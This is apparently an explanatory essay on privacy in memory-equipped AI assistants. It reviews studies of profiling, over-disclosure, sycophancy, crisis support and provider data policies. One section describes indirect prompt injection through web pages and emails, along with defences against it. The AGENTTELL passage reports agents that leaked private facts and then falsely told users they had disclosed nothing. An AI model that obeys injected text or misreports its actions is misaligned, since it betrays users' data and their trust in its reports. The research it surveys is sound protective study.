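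People's past statements can also help predict their answers to new questions. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024, revised 2026) reports the best-known test. An AI interviewed 1,052 American adults about their lives and opinions for about two hours each. A language model then read each transcript and predicted that person's answers to questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running US opinion survey.

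The first version became known for an accuracy of 85%. People don't always repeat their own answers, so the researchers calculated this figure by dividing the model's accuracy by how often participants agreed with themselves two weeks later. As *Identity from the Outside* (2026) points out, this means that fewer than 85% of the answers were right. On the same adjusted scale, a model that knew only demographic details, such as age and gender, scored about 70%.

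The revised version gives the raw figures, using Claude Opus 5.5 for the simulations.

| Basis for the answer | Matches the person's answer |
|---|---|
| Random guess | 35% |
| Most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Demographic details | 60.4% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answer two weeks later | 79.5% |

Predictions based on the interview were about ten percentage points more accurate than always choosing the most popular answer. That is half of the possible improvement, after accounting for how often people change their own answers. The researchers had removed survey questions that overlapped with the interview, but the transcripts still contained the answer to about one question in ten and useful hints for another four in ten. For example, someone who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work.

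Removing 80% of the interview lowered the accuracy of the predictions only from 69.4% to 67.1%. When a model condensed each interview into bullet points, accuracy was 68.7%, so the predictions depended more on the facts in the interview than on how the person spoke. An assistant that deleted Nora's conversations but kept a good summary might lose little of its ability to predict her opinions.

Simulations like these have well-documented flaws. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) built a simulation, or "digital twin", of each person from their answers to more than 500 questions, then compared the twin's answers to new questions with the person's own. Park and colleagues replicated several of the distortions reported in this line of work. A simulation based only on demographic details gave mostly generic answers, matching the person 61% of the time but matching a simulation with no information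 about the person 75% of the time. When given the interview and survey answers, the simulation matched the person 73% of the time and the generic simulation 64% of the time.

The extra information did not help predict how participants behaved in games where they could share or keep real money. On a scale from 0 to 1, predictions based on interviews and surveys were off by 0.29 on average, while predicting the average choice was off by 0.28. The simulated players' choices were too close to those that would maximise their own earnings.

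Chat histories differ from these interviews, which were designed to cover a whole life and had paid participants. Nora's history has a lot about invoices and one bad week in December. But it may grow for years, and she did not prepare what she said for an interviewer. A fair test would use people's chat histories to predict their answers to the same survey and compare the results with the same baselines.

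### Wrong and outdated guesses

Models often describe users in more detail than they have evidence for. Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026), in *The Personalization Mirage*, gave 12 models three facts about each of 150 invented users and asked for things such as a gift idea, a dating profile or a description of the user's flat. Another model checked 143,616 claims in the replies. Depending on the model tested, 35% to 49% of the claims were stereotypes or inventions with no basis in the three facts. The checking model agreed with a human annotator on this question for 95% of 400 sampled claims.

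A claim counted as unsupported even if it happened to be true, so these figures don't mean that nearly half of what an assistant remembers is wrong. Some requests also couldn't be answered without inventing details, such as describing a stranger's flat from three facts. The rate of unsupported claims was 59% for imaginative requests like that one and 27% for concrete ones such as choosing a gift.

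The greater danger is that details the model made up become part of the user's record. In a small pilot by Sun and colleagues, nine of the 12 models added inferred attributes at a steady rate over eight rounds of conversation, and the models that added them fastest removed at most 5%. The pilot used only two fictional users and told the models to preserve earlier attributes, so it shows that inferred attributes can accumulate under such an instruction, but not how often they do in ChatGPT or Gemini.

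Asking a model to check its own guesses is not a reliable way to catch unsupported ones. Qwen3-8B, the model with the most unsupported claims, rated 13% of its own claims as unsupported, while an independent check found 49%.

Even a correct inference can go out of date. *StreamProfileBench* (Wang, Duan and colleagues, 2026) used public posts by more than 7,000 people on five Chinese social media platforms. Models updated a profile of each person as new posts arrived and predicted which topics the person would tag next. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, found 52.3% of the correct tags, compared with 23.7% for random choice and 33.6% for a simpler method that matched similar texts. All the models kept predicting old interests, wrongly selecting between 48% and 72% of the topics that people had already dropped. An assistant that made the same mistake might go on treating Nora as ill long after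 she had recovered.

Errors also affect some people more than others. In the ChatGPT histories that Zaman and Garimella studied, the model inferred from technical questions that the user was male. It correctly identified 89% of the men but only 50% of the women. It placed about half of the Pakistani users in the wrong country, often the United States or Britain, partly because they wrote fluent English. It put none of the 59 people aged 45 or over in that age group.

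Zaman and Garimella conclude that profiling reduces the privacy of people who fit the stereotypes and misdescribes those who don't. They warn that companies could use such profiles to decide who sees offers of credit, jobs or housing. A woman who asks ChatGPT about Linux might then never see an advertisement aimed at women, and she would have no way of knowing why.

### Is an inference a privacy violation in itself?

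One view is that such an inference does not violate privacy. In "The Right to Privacy" (1975), the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson argued that nobody has a right that a fact about them remain unknown. On her view, the wrong lies in how someone learns the fact, for example by using a device to see into a locked safe. Nora let the assistant see her searches, and it drew a conclusion from them, as an observant friend might.

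But the comparison with a friend assumes that Nora could have foreseen the conclusion. In *Beyond PII*, Wang and Feamster (2026) asked 240 people in the United States to judge what a model could infer from short texts, and the participants did only slightly better than chance. It is hard to say that people have accepted an inference they didn't know was possible. A friend also forgets most of what they notice and can't draw such inferences about millions of strangers.

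Under contextual integrity, an inference violates privacy when the recipient should not have the resulting information, or should not use it for the intended purpose. An inference can change the type of information the recipient holds. Nora gave the provider searches about sick pay, and now it has a claim about her mental health. If the assistant infers from her full calendar that she is busy and suggests a later meeting, this breaks no one's expectations. If it infers depression and stores that for use in advertising, it creates a flow of health information that Nora never agreed to.

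A false inference fits the theory less well. If the software wrongly infers from Nora's searches that she is pregnant, no one has learned a secret. But she can still be harmed, because others may treat her as if she were pregnant, and she may have to reveal the real reason for her leave to correct them. This harm may be better described as misrepresentation than as loss of privacy, but it comes from the same practice and gives her a similar reason to object.

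The law is also less settled than Zaman and Garimella suggest. Drawing on work by the legal scholars Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt, they write that rules like the GDPR offer "virtually no protection" against inferred data, which goes too far for the EU. In 2022 the European Court of Justice held that publishing the name of someone's partner can count as processing data about sexual orientation, because readers can infer it. The court applied similar reasoning to website visits in a 2023 case against Meta. If Nora reads a forum for people with depression, a record of the visit may count as health data even before a model infers anything from it.

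## Does an assistant use personal facts only where they belong?

In January Nora's sick pay is lower than her salary, so she asks her assistant to write to her landlord and request a later rent date. The assistant remembers her depression, her medication and her complaint about her manager. The landlord needs her name, her address, the new date and perhaps an explanation that her income has temporarily dropped. Her illness explains the drop, but the letter doesn't need to mention it. She mentioned the illness to get help with a letter to her employer, so telling the landlord about it would breach contextual integrity.

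A blanket ban on telling landlords about health wouldn't work either. If Nora later asked to end her tenancy early on medical grounds, a letter that left out her illness would probably fail. Even then, the landlord wouldn't need to know which tablets she takes.

### Ten invented people and their letters

The most direct test of this judgement is *CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark (a standard set of test cases) presented at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026. The researchers had a language model invent ten people, each with about 147 attributes based on life events such as a promotion or a spouse's affair. Each person had about 46 writing tasks with a named recipient, such as negotiating a lease with a landlord or applying to a bank for a loan.

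The researchers then used GPT-5 to decide which attributes belonged in which message, which meant more than 60,000 decisions. It judged each pair of attribute and task ten times in each of three roles: a person who guards their privacy strictly, a pragmatic person and an unconcerned one. A pair was settled only if all the judgements agreed. On average, a message needed about 7 attributes and had to leave out 84, and the rest stayed undecided.

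Each tested model received all of a person's memories and wrote every message five times. Another model then checked which attributes the messages stated in full. *Completeness* is the average share of the needed attributes that a message included. The *violation* score is the share of a person's attributes that appeared at least once where they didn't belong. It is a worst-case measure, since an attribute counts even if it was misplaced in only one of about 230 drafts.

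| Model | Violations | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15% | 44% |
| GPT-5 | 25% | 57% |
| o3 | 39% | 55% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44% | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 59% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46% | 53% |
| Mistral 7B | 57% | 47% |
| Qwen3 32B | 69% | 58% |

In one lease negotiation, a model told the landlord that the tenant's nursing licence had been suspended. More often, models chose facts from the right area of the user's life but shared too many of them. When GPT-5 wrote to a financial aid office, it included 82% of the financial facts the office needed, but also 14% of those it should have withheld.

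Violations grew with use. GPT-5 had wrongly disclosed 0.1% of attributes after one task and 9.6% after 40. With five drafts of each message, the figure reached 25.1%. Even a small risk adds up this way. If each draft has a probability p of disclosing a certain fact, and the drafts are independent, the probability that at least one of n drafts discloses it is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 1 in 1,000, this is about 4% for 40 drafts and 18% for 200.

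Nora would send only one draft of each letter, so the 9.6% is closer to her situation than the 25.1%. She can also read the letter first and delete any personal fact that doesn't belong. She can't do that if the assistant sends messages itself, as Gemini did in the email test by Jarin and colleagues.

Telling GPT-5 to include only what was necessary reduced violations but also completeness. Letting a model reason before it answered worked better in a comparison of two versions of a Qwen model, where it lowered violations and hardly affected completeness. The table also suggests that letters can be discreet without being less useful, because GPT-5 included nearly as many of the needed facts as Qwen3 32B with about a third of the violations. But GPT-5 had also written the answer key, which may have favoured it.

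The benchmark has other weaknesses. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) points out that many of its memories make sense only when read together, and that much of the released data has no labels, which makes the results hard to reproduce. The tested models are also more than a year old. Newer ones may do better, but not necessarily. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) reports that further training for helpfulness can make a model worse at telling necessary memories from inappropriate ones, so it might, for example, mention an inheritance dispute in a visa application.

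### Facts that no single conversation contained

An assistant can also disclose something its user never said in any one conversation. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?*, built 288 such cases. In one, an early conversation gives the name of a programme that schedules repayments for people behind on their rent. Later conversations connect the user's next payment to that programme and give the payment date. The user then asks the assistant to write a message to a letting office about changing the date. The message doesn't need to mention the repayment schedule, but the assistant has enough information to do so.

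The researchers tested six memory systems with the same model, Qwen3.5-9B, and told the model not to volunteer private facts that the task didn't need. It still disclosed the complete link in 6% to 14% of cases, depending on the memory system, and in 23% when it could read the full conversations. It never did so without the history. Qwen3.5-9B is a small model that completed at most about a fifth of the tasks, so these rates are a poor guide to ChatGPT or Gemini. But a provider that only checks each note for sensitive content would miss such links whichever model it used, because each note is harmless on its own.

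### Memories that affect unrelated answers

A remembered fact can spoil an answer even if only the user sees it. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on cases that each paired invented memories with a question. In 200 cases, the memories came from a different area of life than the question and should not have affected the answer. In another 200, the memories recorded a user's belief or self-image, and the question called for an objective answer. The final 100 tested whether models used memories that would help. The table shows failure rates for some of the models.

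| Model | Irrelevant memory intruded | Answer deferred to the user's beliefs | Helpful memory missed or only partly used |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4% | 59% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | 13% | 88% | 53% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18% | 87.5% | 2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 59.5% | 100% | 4% |
| Grok 4 | 86% | 100% | 5% |
| Median of all 18 | 53% | 98% | 16.5% |

These rates don't show how often such failures happen in ordinary use, because the researchers used a search procedure to find combinations of memories and questions that made models fail. In the first two groups, they also counted a case as a failure if any one of three answers failed. The comparisons are more informative. When the researchers swapped in memories from other cases, intrusions became 2 to 12 times rarer, so the particular memories were causing most of them. The differences between models also show that a model can use helpful memories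 well and still be poor at ignoring unhelpful ones.

Filtering out memories before the model sees them can severely limit its use of helpful ones. A strict filter that passed on only memories closely resembling the question cut intrusions from 50% to 0% and deference to the user's beliefs from 88% to 14%, but it raised failures to use helpful memories from 20% to 97%. When a second model chose the relevant memories, intrusions fell only to 31%, deference hardly changed, and failures to use helpful memories rose from 19% to 27%. The most balanced of the tested instructions was to sort memories by relevance and never treat the user's opinions as facts.

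### Memory and flattery

Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, used memories of real people to study deference. For two weeks, 38 students at American colleges asked a chatbot their ordinary questions, averaging 90 each. The researchers then asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts, with and without information about each student. They adapted the conflicts from posts on a Reddit forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong. They counted an answer as sycophantic, meaning too agreeable, if it didn't suggest that the user had done anything wrong.

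Gemini 2.5 Pro gave sycophantic answers 30% of the time when it had no information about the student. Adding a memory profile, which summarised what the student had told the chatbot, raised this rate by about 45 percentage points. The profile raised the rate by 33 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 points for GPT-4.1 Mini, but did not significantly change GPT-5.1's rate, which started at 41%.

The students' full conversations raised the rates of Gemini, Claude and GPT-4.1 Mini by 2 to 12 points, much less than the profiles drawn from those same conversations did. Jain and colleagues suspect that the difference came from the instruction to personalise that accompanied the profiles. If they are right, a provider could reduce flattery by rewording that instruction, without deleting any memories.

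The models also adapted political explanations to the student, but only when they could infer the student's views. In those cases, students rated the explanations about a quarter to half a point closer to their own views on a four-point scale.

This kind of flattery would affect Nora if she asked whether she had been unfair to her manager. The assistant has only her account, which she gave in the first week of a depressive illness. If it simply sides with her, she may go into her annual review with a grievance that a friend would have questioned.

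### When to bring up a painful fact

In all these tests, the researchers could say in advance which facts belonged in an answer. Whether a painful fact belongs can depend on the day. For *Before Bringing It Up*, Guo, He and Quan (2026) interviewed eight users of AI companions and other chatbots about times when a chatbot remembered or forgot something. One was happily singing karaoke when the companion asked "are you okay?" because the user had been in a low mood two days earlier. Another complained that a companion "cannot tell which memories fit which moment".

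They asked for different kinds of control. One wanted the assistant to ask before using a memory, and others wanted to inspect and correct what it had stored. An assistant could offer both, but asking permission can itself bring up a painful subject, as it would if Nora's assistant asked whether it could mention her depression.

Guo and colleagues turned the interviews into a set of instructions called Reconsider. For each memory, the model checks whether it is still true, whether the user has allowed this use, whether it would improve the reply, whether now is the right time, and how much the memory supports. The model then ignores the memory, uses it without mentioning it, mentions it, or asks the user first without revealing it.

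Reconsider was tested on 80 invented scenarios with five models. In one scenario, a user who had worried about an exam for two weeks wanted to celebrate because it had gone well. With only brief instructions, DeepSeek suggested setting aside "the exam, the sleeplessness" and worries about failing, which brought them up again. With Reconsider, DeepSeek congratulated the user and suggested a meal or a film.

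Two AI judges compared the replies. One preferred Reconsider in 37% of pairs and the brief instructions in 21%. The other preferred Reconsider in 51% and the brief instructions in 28%. The rest were ties. The benefit was clearest for DeepSeek and Gemini, and uncertain for GPT and Claude. Much of the benefit may have come from Reconsider's general advice about conversation. In a follow-up with two of the models, Reconsider was only 6 to 8 points ahead of a version that kept this advice but removed the rules about memory. No users rated the replies, and when both judges had a preference, they disagreed in about a third of cases.

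### When silence does harm

Leaving out a fact can be worse than mentioning it. Some cough medicines interact dangerously with certain antidepressants. If Nora asks what to buy for a cough, the assistant should take her medication into account, even if she dislikes being reminded of it. In tests by Pulipaka and colleagues, GPT-5.2 was best at keeping irrelevant memories out, but it failed to make full use of helpful ones in 23% of cases.

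Reconsider also sometimes made models too cautious. In one scenario, a user couldn't sleep because of "that thing", and the assistant knew of two likely causes, a delayed project and a lease renewal. With Reconsider, Grok said it couldn't guess which one the user meant and named neither. Both judges preferred the reply that named them.

Leaving personal facts unmentioned matters most after a user has had a crisis. *Remembering Is Not Enough* describes 14,256 simulations based on the donated chat histories of 22 people. In two thirds of them, the simulated user had a crisis involving suicidal thoughts, self-harm or severe anxiety halfway through 60 conversations with an assistant with memory. The researchers worked with mental health professionals to decide what good support would include.

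The assistant said something clearly unhelpful in about 2% of the sessions scored. It far more often left out support that the professionals expected, most commonly by not following up or not helping to plan next steps.

| Type of crisis | Sessions with omissions, user never returned to it | Sessions with omissions, user brought it up again |
|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | 83% | 67% |
| Self-harm | 61% | 38% |
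| Suicidal thoughts | 59% | 31% |

The assistant left out more personal facts when the user didn't mention them. This supports having the assistant follow up gently, since people still in distress may not raise the subject themselves. But some people would rather move on, and the omission score doesn't account for them.

The assistant also sometimes mistimed its advice. After a crisis, 7.4% of its advice pushed the user towards next steps too early, compared with 2.3% in calm parts of the same simulations. But when users with anxiety were ready for longer-term help and didn't mention the crisis again, 42% of its advice lagged behind their recovery. The assistant ran on Gemma 4, a model with public weights, so these rates may not apply to the leading assistants.

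### Hostile instructions in web pages and emails

Nobody in these examples was trying to get the user's information. But an assistant that reads web pages or email also takes in text written by strangers. The model receives this text in the same form as its user's request, and it can't reliably tell which instructions to follow. Security researchers call an attack that exploits this weakness *indirect prompt injection*.

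Suppose Nora asks her assistant to summarize an email that contains hidden instructions to pass on details about her. The attack works only if the assistant reads the instructions, has access to private information and can send information out, such as by email, form or web request. Removing any one of these conditions prevents the leak, but also takes away something people want from an assistant.

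Attack success rates vary widely with the model and the definition of success. In *WASP* (2025), Ivan Evtimov and colleagues placed simple hostile instructions on test websites. Agents, assistants that carry out tasks on their own, began to follow the instructions in up to 86% of cases but often failed to achieve the attacker's goal. In *AirGapAgent* (2024), Eugene Bagdasarian and colleagues found that a single manipulative message reduced a Gemini Ultra agent's protection of user data from 94% to 45%.

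In Bagdasarian and colleagues' defence, a separate model that receives nothing from the outsider first selects the facts the task needs. The agent receives only those facts, so it has nothing else to disclose even if it fails to resist the outsider's message. With this design, protection was 97%.

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), by Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues, describes a system that plans its steps from the user's request alone and restricts where each piece of data may go. The system completed 77% of a standard set of tasks, while an unprotected system completed 84%. Current models may resist hostile text better than those in these studies, but restricting what the agent can see or send still works when the model fails to resist it.

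### What an agent's clicks reveal

A website can learn about a user from what the user's agent clicks, even without any hostile text. Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AGENTTELL* with six models, including Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash. Each agent first did a task on one website that revealed a private fact, such as the user's trade union. It then did a task on a second site, which offered one option for each possible value of that fact and a general option that revealed nothing. The instructions included "Don't tell any website about my other accounts or my personal details."

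The agents still chose the option that matched the private fact in 61% of 7,630 sessions. In the trade union example, they did so in 90%. Browsers stop one website from reading another's data, but that doesn't help when the agent carries the fact from one site to the next.

Neither chance nor a fixed preference for certain options can explain the result. The researchers shuffled the options and varied the private fact, and agents picked any given option only 1.2% of the time when a different one matched the user. Agents that hadn't visited the first site chose the general option in 87% of sessions.

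The agents seemed to recognise some disclosures but not others. They rarely revealed which bank or health provider the user had, and often entered health details by hand to avoid linking an account. But they readily revealed the user's occupation or subscription level by opening a page meant for people in that occupation or at that level. In 18% of sessions, the agent noted beforehand that it would not share what it had learned, but in more than half of those it revealed the fact anyway.

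Some of these choices may have been attempts to be helpful. A user who asks for relevant resources may want those for their own profession, and would probably click on them if they were browsing without an agent. The websites were also simple imitations, and each offered a general option that worked as well as the specific ones. On real sites, the general option may be slower, more expensive or missing.

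Shahriar and colleagues recommend that agents choose the general option when it is enough and carry only the necessary facts from one task to the next. They didn't test either measure, but their results offer some support for the second. Agents were far less likely to reveal a fact when the first task didn't require it, mainly because they seldom wrote it down. When they did, they revealed it more than 80% of the time.

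Users can't rely on the agent to tell them about such a leak. In 34.5% of the sessions where an agent revealed the fact, its final message denied disclosing any personal details or account information. In one session, Claude opened the guide for the user's subscription plan and then said it had used the plan's name only "internally", but the website had logged which guide it opened.

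## What may the provider do with the history?

Even if Nora's assistant never mentions her depression to a landlord or a website, the provider still holds the conversation. The provider may scan the text for abuse, show it to a reviewer, train a model on it or use it to choose an advertisement. Users can switch off only some of these uses.

### Two studies of the companies' rules

Most of what outsiders know about these uses comes from the companies' own documents. In *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, King, Klyman and colleagues (2025) analysed 28 of these documents from six American developers: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Stanford researchers started from each company's main privacy policy as of May 2025 and followed its links to more specific policies and help pages. They also opened an account with each chatbot to find the policies that new users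 see. They coded the documents by hand, mainly using categories from California's consumer privacy law, and a second person reviewed each coder's work.

The researchers found that all six companies appear to train on users' chats by default. The evidence is weakest for Amazon, whose written policies did not mention AI training. There, they relied on a notice in Amazon's chatbot, Nova, about using interactions to improve "our services, including AI models".

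Christakis, a law professor at University Grenoble Alpes, similarly compared ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek in February 2026, and also recorded the warnings and settings in each product. He covered only adults' text conversations on personal accounts, and left out Copilot and Meta AI because they are built into larger products. He too concluded that all five products train on users' conversations by default, although he could not find a clear description of DeepSeek's default.

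Neither study inspected a company's systems, so neither can show how many conversations employees read, how well the software removes names before training, or whether deleted chats disappear on time. An opt-out could also fail for months without any change to the policy that describes it. Policies also change quickly. Anthropic reversed its training rule after King and colleagues had collected their documents but before they published.

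### Storage

OpenAI and its service providers store an ordinary ChatGPT conversation, in the United States and elsewhere, until the user deletes it. OpenAI then normally has 30 days to erase it. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, updated in October 2026, sets a default of 18 months, which users can change to three months, 36 months or no limit. Meta told users in 2024 that it keeps information for as long as it needs it to provide its products, comply with the law or protect its own or others' interests, which could allow almost any period.

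King and colleagues report that every developer appears to keep some chat data indefinitely, mostly for safety investigations or quality checks. They found that three developers, Amazon, Meta and OpenAI, keep the chats themselves indefinitely.

Temporary chats aren't kept as long as ordinary ones, but they aren't always separate from the rest of the history. OpenAI may keep one for up to 30 days for safety purposes. Since at least October 2026, users have been able to choose at the start of a temporary chat whether it can use existing memories. If Nora allowed this, ChatGPT could bring up her medical leave in a conversation that she expected to start without any of her history. If she then saved the chat, it would become an ordinary one, which OpenAI could train on if her settings allowed.

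Google's November change made retention longer for people who keep their Gemini history off. McNeal reports that Google keeps their chats for two months, which is about 20 times the old limit. The change is therefore worse for people who turned history off so that Google would hold as little as possible.

### Safety checks

Providers use *classifiers*, programs that sort text into categories, to look for abuse. At Anthropic, according to Christakis, specially trained versions of Claude check conversations as they happen. Another system summarises a whole account's activity to detect patterns that no single chat would reveal, such as an automated propaganda campaign. Anthropic may pass flagged conversations to human reviewers.

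When a classifier flags a conversation, Anthropic keeps the text for up to two years and the classifier's scores, which indicate why it flagged the conversation, for up to seven. If Nora's conversation were flagged in December 2026, Anthropic could keep the text until December 2028 and the scores until December 2033.

Users can't switch these checks off. Anthropic may also use flagged conversations to improve its safety models, even if the user has opted out of model training. Google uses chats to protect "Google, our users and the public", with help from human reviewers, even when history is off or the chat is temporary.

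The companies have a strong reason not to offer an opt-out here, since people planning abuse would use it. But that reason justifies checking conversations more clearly than keeping them for years. Because abuse is rare, most of what even an accurate classifier flags may be harmless. If 10 in 100,000 conversations were abusive, a classifier that caught all 10 but wrongly flagged one in 1,000 of the others would also flag about 100 harmless conversations. Christakis accepts the need for safety monitoring, but wants providers to tell users when a conversation goes to a reviewer, or at least give them a log of who has had access.

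### Human review

OpenAI lists four reasons why its employees or contractors may read a conversation: to investigate abuse or a security incident, to provide support, to handle legal matters, and to improve its models. Opting out of training removes only the last reason. OpenAI says it limits access to people who need it for their work and logs all access.

At Google, reviewers judge whether Gemini's replies were poor, inaccurate or harmful and suggest better ones, which Google uses to improve its models. Until the November change, users had to turn off Keep Activity to stop this kind of review for future chats. Doing so didn't affect chats that reviewers had already read, which Google keeps for up to three years even if the user deletes the originals. A reviewed copy of Nora's letter could therefore exist until December 2029.

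Google disconnects chats from the user's account before sending them to its contractors, and Anthropic also separates reviewed conversations from the user's ID. This helps less when the text itself identifies someone. Nora's certificate probably shows her name, and her messages mention her employer's business and her manager. King and colleagues write that contract workers at Meta told reporters they routinely saw identifiable information in chats. The reporters identified at least one person from the material they were shown.

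No provider in Christakis's comparison tells users which of their conversations a person has read, though the companies do warn them about review. TechRadar's *Gemini warned me humans might review my chats* quotes a message in the app that tells people who keep activity on not to enter information they "wouldn't want reviewed or used", and OpenAI's help page gives similar advice. Christakis praises Google's openness but doubts that a warning is enough. He cites a task force of European data protection authorities, which concluded in 2024 that a company can't make users responsible for protecting what they type. The warning also conflicts with the product, because an assistant that offers to help with a sick-leave letter encourages people to enter the kind of information the warning tells them to leave out.

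All five providers promise in some form not to sell user data, but this doesn't rule out sharing it with contractors who work on their behalf. OpenAI says it gives its service providers the minimum they need, under strict confidentiality, and may send them selected content for labelling and safety work. Christakis complains that users usually can't find out which contractors see readable conversations and which receive only edited or summarised data. He doesn't object to the sharing in principle, and notes that outside checks can even protect privacy. Users have no general way to refuse this sharing, though opting out of training should remove one reason for it.

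### Training use

According to OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on*, training is on by default for the Free, Plus and Pro plans. Users can turn it off without losing their chat history, but the opt-out applies only to new conversations. OpenAI says it takes steps to reduce the personal information in its training data, but doesn't say how much remains. In May 2025, Microsoft was the only developer in the study by King and colleagues to say it removed specific kinds of identifying and sensitive data from chats before training. It also excluded the contents of uploaded files, so under those rules Nora's certificate would have stayed out of its training data.

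OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* explains that if someone who has opted out gives a reply a thumbs up or thumbs down, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation. If Nora gave her finished letter a thumbs up, OpenAI could also train on her diagnosis and her complaint about her manager. Christakis found the same rule at xAI, the company behind Grok.

Google's October rules went further by letting it collect the last 24 hours of a user's chats if they submitted feedback with Keep Activity off. Google could use these chats, including uploads and data from connected apps, to improve its models. It keeps reviewed feedback and the related conversations for up to three years. Clicking a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button doesn't look like permission to use a day's conversations, even though a reviewer may well need some context to understand a complaint, as Google says.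 Christakis recommends that providers respect the opt-out even when a user submits feedback, or at least show a notice before treating the feedback as permission.

At Anthropic, the choice about training also affects how long the company keeps chats. Until September 2025, it did not train on personal users' chats unless they submitted feedback. It then switched training on by default for its Free, Pro and Max plans, and existing users had to accept the new terms or change the setting by 28 September. Anthropic may keep conversations in its internal systems for up to five years if training is on and up to 30 days if it is off. The five-year period doesn't apply to conversations that users delete, and neither period determines how long users can see their old chats in the app. Reopening an old conversation brings it under the current setting, so a chat from before the change can become training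 data.

Anthropic has published its reasons for these periods, but Christakis argues that the two choices should be separate. Nora might be happy for this month's chats to help improve Claude but not want Anthropic to keep them until December 2031.

### Could a model repeat what a user told it?

A model can sometimes reproduce text from its training data. Christakis describes a study from early 2026 by A. Feder Cooper and colleagues, who asked models to continue passages from well-known novels. Gemini 2.5 reproduced 76.8% of *Harry Potter and the Philosopher's Stone*, and Grok 3 reproduced 70.3%.

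Private conversations are harder to extract. The researchers already had the books and could prompt the model with a known passage, but a stranger who wanted Nora's letter wouldn't know how it began. Text that appears many times in the training data is also easier to recover, and her letter should appear only once. Christakis found few documented cases of a leading chatbot harmfully revealing one user's identifiable chats to another. He also cites Google DeepMind's tests of its Gemini 2 models, which found no personal information in the output it classified as memorised, though its detection method limits that result.

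The danger is probably greater for someone with an unpublished idea, because a model could pick up an unusual term or argument without copying any sentence. The training setting matters more to Nora for its side effects. At OpenAI it determines whether staff may read her chats to improve the models, and at Anthropic how long the company keeps them.

OpenAI says it trains on conversations because real questions make its models more accurate, more useful and safer. This is plausible, since users bring problems that a company's own testers might not think of. King and colleagues object that people who never changed a setting have not really agreed, and that the need for more data pushes companies to collect more than a service requires. Anthropic built a leading assistant for years without training on conversations by default, which suggests that the practice isn't indispensable. But an opt-in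 would probably yield less data, perhaps from a less varied group of users.

For users in the EU and the UK, Google asks for consent to use Memory, but relies on its "legitimate interests" as the legal basis for using chats to improve its models. People may object to this second use. For health data, a legitimate interest is not enough on its own, because Article 9 of the GDPR also applies.

### Data from the company's other products

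A large company can combine conversations with data from other sources. King and colleagues quote Microsoft's statement that it trains AI on data from Bing, MSN and Copilot and on people's interactions with its ads. Meta may use posts, photos and captions, though not private messages. In some regions, Google may import an adult's calling or texting history into their Gemini activity, for example to suggest contacts.

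Google also announced in July 2026 that it would train AI on photos and other material people upload through Search unless they opt out, according to Axios' *What happens to the secrets you share with AI*. On 1 December, TechRadar's *Google is finally letting you keep your Search History* reported that users will be able to keep their history from Search, Maps and Shopping while refusing AI training on it. Previously, refusing meant giving up the history. Training stays on unless the user opts out, and the new setting will take months to reach everyone. Nora's December search about sick pay could therefore become training data before she can refuse without losing her search history.

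The training setting doesn't cover personalisation, which Axios argues now matters more. A model trained on millions of conversations is unlikely to retain details about Nora, but a system that personalises her replies or recommendations is designed to use them.

### Advertising in ChatGPT

In May 2024, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the combination of advertising and AI "uniquely unsettling" and described ads as a last resort. On 9 February 2026, OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT for signed-in adults in the United States on the Free plan and the Go subscription plan. Christakis describes how the test worked at launch.

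The ads were labelled and appeared below ChatGPT's answers. By default, OpenAI could choose them using the current conversation, past chats, memories and the user's reactions to earlier ads. If users turned this personalisation off, OpenAI matched ads only to the current conversation. To avoid ads entirely, they had to pay for a higher plan or accept tighter limits on free use. Temporary chats had no ads, and OpenAI excluded sensitive or regulated topics.

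OpenAI promised that ads would not influence ChatGPT's answers and that advertisers would receive only aggregate figures on how their ads performed. It repeated on its October help page that it doesn't share conversations with advertisers. But OpenAI can keep conversations from advertisers and still use them itself to select ads. An advertiser might also learn something about a user from a click. If ChatGPT shows an ad for a recruitment site while someone is asking how to leave a job, the site's owner can guess why they clicked without seeing the chat.

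Advertisers also want to know whether an ad led to a sale. Websites often measure this with a *cookie*, a small piece of data stored in the browser that lets a company recognise a returning visitor. In September 2026, *OpenAI's new ad tracker may know what you do after you leave* (Tom's Guide) reported that an independent researcher had found what appeared to be a tracking system connected to OpenAI's advertising business. It reportedly uses a cookie that can follow people from ChatGPT to other websites. If the researcher is right, OpenAI could add some of what people do on those sites to what it already knows about them. Its promise not to give conversations to advertisers doesn't cover information it receives from other sites.

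### Who pays for free access?

OpenAI's main argument for ads is that they pay for free access. Christakis reports that OpenAI lost nearly $8 billion in 2025 and that only about 5% of its roughly 800 million weekly users paid. Early advertisers paid $60 per thousand views, or six cents per view. At that price, covering the 2025 loss would take about 133 billion views, or around 175 a year for each user who doesn't pay. The number needed would probably be higher, because the early price came from large brands advertising to Americans. Even so, these figures help explain why OpenAI gave up its reluctance to run ads.

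Anthropic promised in February 2026 to keep Claude free of ads, arguing that even clearly separated ads would be out of place in a tool that people use for sensitive subjects and focused work. Its Super Bowl commercials mocked the idea of ads in AI assistants. OpenAI's Sam Altman called the campaign dishonest and accused Anthropic of selling "an expensive product to rich people". Both companies were promoting their own business models, and Anthropic did not rule out allowing ads later, promising only to explain its reasons if it did.

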